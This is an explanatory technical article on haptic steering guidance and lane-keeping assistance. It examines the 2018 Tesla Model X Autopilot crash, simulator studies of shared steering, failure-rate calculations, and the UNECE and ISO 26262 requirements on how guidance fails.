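*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the clearest official account of a steering failure in a production car. It concerns Tesla's Autopilot. On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, next to a left-hand exit lane. A gore, a paved wedge that traffic is not supposed to enter, separated the two lanes. It was 192 m long and ended at a concrete barrier.

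In the crash described in GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. The system stopped detecting the lane lines and began to follow lines to the left, into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it detected the lines on both sides of the gore and followed them as though they marked a lane. In the last five seconds, the car sped up from about 63 to 71 mph because it was returning to its set speed and had not detected the barrier. The driver did not brake or steer. The car hit the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier, and he died of his injuries.

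The steering assistance kept working, but it steered the car to the wrong place and gave no alert. At its speed, the car needed more than six seconds to travel the length of the gore, over twice the average takeover time, so a driver who was watching the road would probably have had time to steer away.

This driver was probably looking at his phone, which had a game active. NTSB found the car had detected no torque from him for 34.4% of the time Autopilot was on, including at about six seconds before the crash. At that speed, with a vehicle ahead, Autopilot did not show its first visual warning until three minutes after it last detected torque. A car at 70 mph travels about 5.6 km in that time.

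The car had also steered towards this gore before. According to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veered left before a fatal crash?*, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards it on 27 February. The car had detected the driver's hands, and two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. That account does not specify whether the driver or the system made the correction, but ABC7 News reports that he had to take control on earlier trips to stay in his lane. He therefore seems to have known about the fault, like the simulator drivers who coped better with predictable failures, but this could help him only if he was looking at the road when it recurred.

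The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering, the driver's distraction and his over-reliance on the system. The evidence does not show whether he played the game because he trusted Autopilot to steer or would have played it in any car. Investigators also concluded that steering torque is a poor measure of whether a driver is paying attention, which is consistent with the nudging in the Tesla study.

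The crash also does not show how drivers cope with haptic guidance that keeps working while they steer. A driver with a hand on the wheel might have felt it turn towards the gore, or might have let it turn, as people who rely on guidance do. The other three Autopilot crashes that NTSB discusses are even less informative about lost steering, because the cars hit semitrailers in two cases and a fire truck in the third.

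Crashes after a loss of guidance may also go unrecognised. The NTSB found that most cars' event data recorders did not store whether partial automation was on, and no rule required them to. If a car ran wide in a bend two seconds after its lane centring stopped, the crash could be recorded as an ordinary case of a driver leaving the road.

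## How designers choose the strength, type and failure behaviour of the guidance

Manufacturers have little field data on the harm caused by failures, because crash records may not show whether the assistance was on. They use simulator results, safety standards and judgement to weigh that harm against the benefit of steadier everyday driving. They choose how strong the guidance is, when it acts, whether its strength changes, how the car monitors the driver, and what happens to the torque when the system fails.

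### Support and authority

In the guidance law given earlier, a single gain K sets both how much of the steering the motor does when the driver agrees with it and how hard the motor pushes back when the driver doesn't. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, used a Delft controller that separates the two. It has a reference path, a support share λ (the fraction of the steering torque that the motor supplies along that path), a correction for leaving the path, and an authority setting, which is the stiffness of a virtual spring that pulls the steering wheel towards the angle the controller has calculated.

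In a steady bend, with the car on its reference path, their equations reduce to

$$T_g = \lambda K_{sw}\theta_r + K_A(\theta_r - \theta)$$

T_g is the guidance torque, θ_r the reference wheel angle, θ the actual angle, K_sw the wheel's ordinary stiffness and K_A the authority. When the driver holds the reference angle, the bracketed term is zero, so authority has no effect and the motor supplies the share λ. When the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from that angle, the spring pushes back with 0.085 N·m at the lowest authority in the experiment and 0.255 N·m at the highest.

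Zwaan and colleagues never switched the guidance off, but the formula indicates what a failure would do. A driver who follows the guidance loses the share λ at any level of authority. Zwaan and colleagues set λ at 80%. By the drift formula used earlier, a car with 0.9 m to spare on their bends (500 m radius, 86 km/h) would reach the line about 1.4 seconds after the failure. With λ at 50%, it would take 1.8 seconds. A driver who is pushing against the guidance also loses the spring's resistance, and the stiffest spring releases three times as much torque as the softest.

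A designer worried about drivers who let the guidance steer should lower the support share, though this gives every driver more work. Lower authority helps drivers who fight the guidance, but it also makes the guidance easier to push aside by mistake. Doubling a single gain, as the Delft shutdown experiment did, raises both the risk that drivers let the guidance steer and the risk that they fight it.

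### When failures outweigh the benefit

The figures from that shutdown experiment allow a rough break-even calculation, but only as an illustration, because they cover one bend, one speed and 32 drivers.

Let M be the result in manual driving, W the result with working guidance and F the result just after a failure. If the guidance fails in a share p of bends, the average result is (1 − p)W + pF. This equals the manual result when

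$$p = \frac{M-W}{F-W}$$

With double gain, the average largest lateral error was 0.265 m when the guidance worked (W), 0.681 m when it failed (F), and 0.451 m across the two bends that drivers steered manually (M). The break-even share is (M − W)/(F − W) = 0.186/0.416, so by this measure drivers would be better off without the guidance only if it failed in more than about 45% of bends.

Another measure is the chance that a driver strays more than 0.9 m, which puts the side of a 1.8 m wide car over the line in a 3.6 m lane. This calculation assumes that the largest errors follow a normal distribution with the published means and standard deviations. After a failure with double gain, 0.9 m lies (0.9 − 0.681)/0.271 = 0.81 standard deviations above the mean, so 21% of drivers stray further than that. With working guidance, it lies 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is below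 one in 100,000. For manual drivers, the chance is 0.38% in one bend and 0.12% in the other, or 0.25% on average. The break-even share by this measure is 0.25/21, or 1.2%. Using only one of the manual bends gives 0.6% or 1.8%.

The table repeats the calculation for all four kinds of guidance in the experiment.

| Guidance | Break-even share, by average largest error | Chance of exceeding 0.9 m after a failure | Break-even share, by chance of exceeding 0.9 m |
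|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, double gain | 45% | 21% | 1.2% |
| Continuous | 50% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Bandwidth, stops below 0.1 m | 77% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Bandwidth, stops below 0.5 m | 76% | 0.35% | 71% |

Halving the gain nearly triples the failure rate a designer can accept if the criterion is the chance of leaving the lane, but barely changes it if the criterion is the average. The figures for bandwidth guidance are the least reliable, because drivers who lost that guidance did not differ significantly from manual drivers.

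The two measures give different results because an average treats every centimetre equally. If one driver moves from 0.4 m to 0.2 m off centre and another from 0.8 m to 1.0 m, the average stays the same, although the second car is now over the line. With double gain, a failure increases the distance from the centre by 0.23 m on average and working guidance reduces it by 0.19 m per bend, so little more than one good bend offsets a failure. A failure also raises the chance of leaving the lane by 20.7 percentage points, while working guidance can lower it by at most 0.25 points, because the chance was only 0.25% with manual driving. By that measure, it takes at least 82 good bends to offset one failure.

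These results depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. A driver's largest error cannot be negative, and its distribution is probably skewed, with a few drivers making much larger errors than the rest. A lognormal distribution, which has that shape, gives manual drivers a 1.4% chance of exceeding 0.9 m with the same means and standard deviations, and raises the break-even share for double gain to about 6%. A sample of 32 drivers is too small to show which distribution is right so far from the average. The Delft team published its data for each driver, so a reader could at least replace the 21% with a count.

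The Delft experiment's other limits bias its results in both directions. The advance warning and the cut-off before the bend probably make failures look milder than they would be on a road, where failures may also cluster in the bends that are hardest to steer. The fixed speed and the counting of every line crossing as harm make failures look worse.

Real dropout rates are close enough to these shares to matter. The hands-on cars in AAA's traffic test lost some assistance about once every 35 km. If those losses were spread randomly along the road, about 1.1% of 389 m stretches, the length analysed at Delft, would contain one. The comparison is loose because those cars were moving slowly, but it suggests that manufacturers can't dismiss failures as too rare to count.

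### Between continuous and bandwidth guidance

Bandwidth guidance tolerates failures best but is somewhat less comfortable. Small errors in lane detection don't affect it while the car stays inside the band. It needs a warning more than other types do, because drivers seldom notice when it has stopped working. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) proposes a smooth transition to avoid the abrupt switching at the edge of the band.

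Zwaan and colleagues tested that idea by varying the guidance's authority with the time to line crossing. Above two seconds, the spring had the wheel's ordinary stiffness, 0.0085 N·m per degree. Below that, it stiffened along part of a cosine curve, reaching 0.0135 at one second and 0.0255 at the line. They chose two seconds partly because earlier research had found that drivers on straight roads correct their course at about 1.3 seconds. The maximum stiffness was the highest that drivers in pilot testing accepted without complaint.

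One version stiffened the wheel in both directions. The other stiffened it only towards the nearby line, so a driver steering away from the line met no extra resistance.

Fourteen people, on average 26 years old, drove a road with 16 bends and lanes that alternated between 3.6 m and 2.2 m wide. Each person drove manually, with fixed low authority, with fixed high authority and with both adaptive versions. In the narrow lanes, conflict torque was significantly lower with the adaptive versions than with fixed high authority, and Zwaan reports that drivers found the workload lower. Results did not differ between the two adaptive versions.

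Zwaan and colleagues conclude that adaptive authority keeps the safety margins of high authority with less conflict. But their measure of safety, the average of the lowest tenth of times to line crossing, did not differ significantly between any of the controllers, including the one with fixed low authority. The experiment therefore does not establish that high authority was safer than low authority. Fourteen drivers may have been too few to detect a difference, or the 80% support share, which was the same throughout, may have provided most of the safety margin.

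Guidance whose authority rises near the lane line is strongest when the driver is closest to leaving the lane, which is the worst moment to lose it. On a wide road the spring would seldom be stiff, so most failures would remove little stiffness, but the few that happened near the line would remove a lot. In the narrow lanes, the time to line crossing also changed abruptly, and the torque sometimes jumped with it, which a driver might mistake for a fault.

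### Guidance that responds to grip

The strength of the guidance could depend on the driver instead of the road. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2020) estimated drivers' grip with an armband, as in the lane-change experiment described earlier. In one version, the guidance gain fell from 1 to 0 as grip rose from nothing to the driver's maximum, and in another it rose from 0 to 1. Ten men aged 20 to 25 made double lane changes at 50 km/h in a moving simulator at the University of Tokyo.

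| | Manual | Fixed gain 1 | Fixed gain 0.5 | Weaker with firmer grip | Stronger with firmer grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's torque (N·m) | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Distance from lane centre after first lane change (m) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Grip (% of maximum) | 8.1 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Guidance that weakened as drivers gripped the wheel harder did best overall, although its lane error was not significantly smaller than with a fixed gain of 1. Drivers used only about 8% of their maximum grip, so the gain averaged roughly 0.92 in this version and 0.08 in the version that strengthened with grip. In effect, the experiment compared strong guidance with very weak guidance. The small reductions in gain may still have helped, because drivers turned the wheel less far than with a fixed gain of 1.

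Guidance that strengthens as the driver's grip loosens gives the most help to the drivers who are least prepared to lose it. Guidance that strengthens as the grip tightens would make a failure less disruptive for drivers with a loose grip, because they would have little guidance to lose, but it would push hardest against drivers who had tightened their grip to override it. With either policy, the designer has to choose between better everyday assistance and a less disruptive failure.

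Software might also anticipate conflicts between the driver and the guidance. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Steering Intention Prediction for Human-Machine Shared Systems of Intelligent Vehicles*, trained a neural network on simulator data from 18 drivers to predict the driver's torque over the next sixth of a second. Its typical error was a third lower than that of a simpler network. A sixth of a second is long enough for the system to reduce torque that opposes the driver, but far too short to prepare the driver for a loss of torque.

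JTEKT, a maker of steering systems, has applied the idea of shifting authority to real cars. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes a controller that runs on mass-produced steering hardware and lets the driver take over without switching the automation off. Several drivers tried it in a real vehicle and steered smoothly with less effort. The controller can collaborate with the driver or compete for control, but the researchers assumed that another part of the car had already decided which was appropriate. That decision is difficult to make when a camera has misread the road.

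### Warnings and checks on the driver

A warning helps only if the driver can act on it, so cars also check that the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road. UNECE, the United Nations body responsible for the main international vehicle rules, sets time limits for these checks in Regulation 171.

Above 10 km/h, the car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after at most five seconds without hands on it. It may wait up to five seconds more if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away from the road, the car must ask them to look back after at most five seconds and make the request more insistent within three more. Within another five seconds, it must tell the driver to take over. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start stopping at the latest 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 100 km/h, it would have travelled 500 m by then.

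These limits are much tighter than Regulation 79's for lane keeping alone, which allow 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before the first warning. Even so, a car can leave its lane within about two seconds of losing the guidance in a bend, so a driver who looks away could cross the line before the first request is due. The checks limit how long a driver is unready, and therefore how often the guidance fails while a driver is unready.

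A driver can also pass the hands-on check by resting a hand on the rim without applying torque. The driver models showed that measuring the driver's torque would not reliably reveal reliance either.

### Backup hardware

A car can fade out the guidance torque only if it still has a working motor, power and a path to follow. The motor is the easiest to back up. Some electric power-steering units have two sets of windings, each with its own electronics, so the motor can still produce some torque after one fault. Guidance needs only a small part of a steering motor's torque. In the Tokyo simulator, the steering system could produce 70 N·m, while the guidance never exceeded 5 N·m. A motor with one working set of windings could therefore keep guiding for a few seconds, though in a real car it would also have to provide power steering.

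A lost camera image is harder to replace, but the car can keep using the last stretch of lane the camera detected. If that stretch reached 60 m ahead, the car would have about 2.2 seconds of known path at 100 km/h, enough to fade out the guidance over two seconds. A longer fade would need a map, a second camera or the track of the car in front.

Memory does not help when the camera has misread the road, because the car would then fade out a torque that points the wrong way. Backup hardware can detect that error only if it senses the road independently. If a camera confuses old lane markings with new ones, a duplicate camera will do the same.

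The rules already require a backup for steering itself, and in May 2026 a UN working party approved an amendment to Regulation 79 to make this clearer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a car must still steer as well as an intact one when steering commands no longer reach the wheels by the normal route. No equivalent requirement applies to guidance, because the driver is its backup. That reasoning fails for vehicles without a steering wheel, which authorities can approve under another amendment adopted in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2025).

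### What the regulations require

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2019) covers steering equipment in general, including lane keeping without speed control. Countries that have signed the underlying agreement apply the regulation when they approve new vehicles, but the United States has not signed the agreement.

Both regulations require that a driver can override the steering with no more than 50 N of force at the rim. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is 9.5 N·m, nearly four times the 2.5 N·m at which a car earns full marks for effort from Euro NCAP. If the guidance steers the wrong way, a driver could therefore have to push much harder in a car that only just meets the legal limit than in one with full marks. For emergency steering, which acts only to avoid a collision, UNECE applies the same 50 N limit and requires a visual warning if the system fails.

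Regulation 79 addresses sudden loss of assistance by requiring lane keeping to keep assisting when the car reaches the system's limits. An amendment in force since October 2022, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, states that this may not be possible in conditions the manufacturer sets out in its safety concept, the document that explains how the design stays safe.

UNECE Regulation 171 requires the system to avoid, as far as possible, a sudden loss of steering support at its limits, and to warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration. UNECE wrote that clause for a driver who gives no steering input while a front tyre starts to cross the lane line, so it doesn't clearly apply to a driver who supplies a third of the torque, as haptic guidance intends.

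A separate clause requires the system to detect failures that affect safety, including a blocked or misaligned sensor. The system must then reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe, and warn the driver. The driver must be able to control the vehicle when a failure occurs, allowing for reaction time. The regulation does not set a minimum time for reducing assistance, a maximum drift or the share of drivers who must be able to cope. The manufacturer proposes how to meet the requirements, and the approval authority judges the proposal. If the system does not detect a failure, it will neither reduce its assistance gradually nor warn the driver, but the manufacturer must still account for such failures in the safety concept.

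The regulation does limit jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes. The jerk that the system generates, averaged over half a second, must stay below 5 m/s³. Losing all the steering at once in the 750 m bend at 100 km/h would remove about 1.0 m/s² of sideways acceleration, an average jerk of 2.1 m/s³ over half a second. This would be within the limit, even if the limit applied to a shutdown.

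Another requirement pushes designers towards strong guidance. The system must keep the car from unintentionally crossing the lane line at sideways accelerations up to a limit that the manufacturer declares, which can be at most 3 m/s² for cars. A car reaches that maximum at 100 km/h in a bend of about 257 m radius. Guidance that does only half the steering would have difficulty meeting the requirement if the driver did nothing, so a manufacturer who wants drivers to keep steering has to declare a low limit or find another way to involve them.

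The rules are also moving towards hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026) reports that a new series of amendments to Regulation 171 was adopted in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, during the drafting Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that the new allowances for hands-off driving might bring assistance too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs describes a further proposal that would let cars drive at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel. If the steering assistance stopped at that speed in the 750 m bend, with nobody holding the wheel, the car would reach the line in about one second.

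### Controllability under ISO 26262

The UN rules require failures to be controllable, and ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines classes of controllability. Engineers list each hazard, such as a sudden loss of guidance in a bend, and rate how severe the harm could be, how often drivers meet the situation, and how many people could avoid the harm. They rate controllability as C0 if the hazard is controllable in general, C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer than 90% could.

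The three ratings together set an integrity level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and test the system. For a potentially fatal hazard in a situation that drivers meet on almost every trip, a C3 rating leads to level D and a C2 rating to level C. The target rate for random hardware failures that would cause the hazard is below one per 100 million hours at level D and below one per 10 million hours at level C.

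Gain can affect the classification. Assuming a normal distribution and counting any lane departure as harm, the shutdown figures imply that 79% of drivers would have avoided harm at double gain, which is C3, and 93% at normal gain, which is C2. Halving the gain from double to normal would then allow hardware that fails ten times as often. Many lane departures end harmlessly, so a manufacturer could argue for a milder class in both cases.

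Under ISO 26262's guidance, a fairly small test can support a C2 rating. If all 20 drivers in a test cope with the fault, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers would. A design with a fault that 7% of drivers could not control would still pass nearly one such test in four. The result also depends on who takes part, because alert drivers who expect a fault will cope better than someone who has used the system daily for a year. ISO 26262 assumes a licensed driver who is fit to drive, but it also tells manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse.

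ISO 26262 covers faults, and a camera that works as designed but misreads worn lane markings has no fault. Harm from that kind of limitation falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. Manufacturers therefore analyse a broken motor and a misread bend under different rules, although the driver may have to correct the same drift in both cases.

### What the ratings reward

Ratings influence design where the regulations leave designers a choice. Euro NCAP and IIHS favour systems that stay on while the driver steers, which discourages the abrupt switch-off that follows a small correction in some cars, a common source of sudden loss. But the Euro NCAP items described earlier, including the covered-sensor test, do not score how abruptly the torque ends or how far the car drifts if the torque ends in a bend.

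Together, the Euro NCAP items may also increase reliance. A car is more likely to get full marks in both the S-bend test and the steering-effort test if it has a high support share and low authority, in the Delft controller's terms. Such a car is pleasant to use and easy to correct when it steers wrongly, but its driver may be supplying very little torque when the guidance stops.
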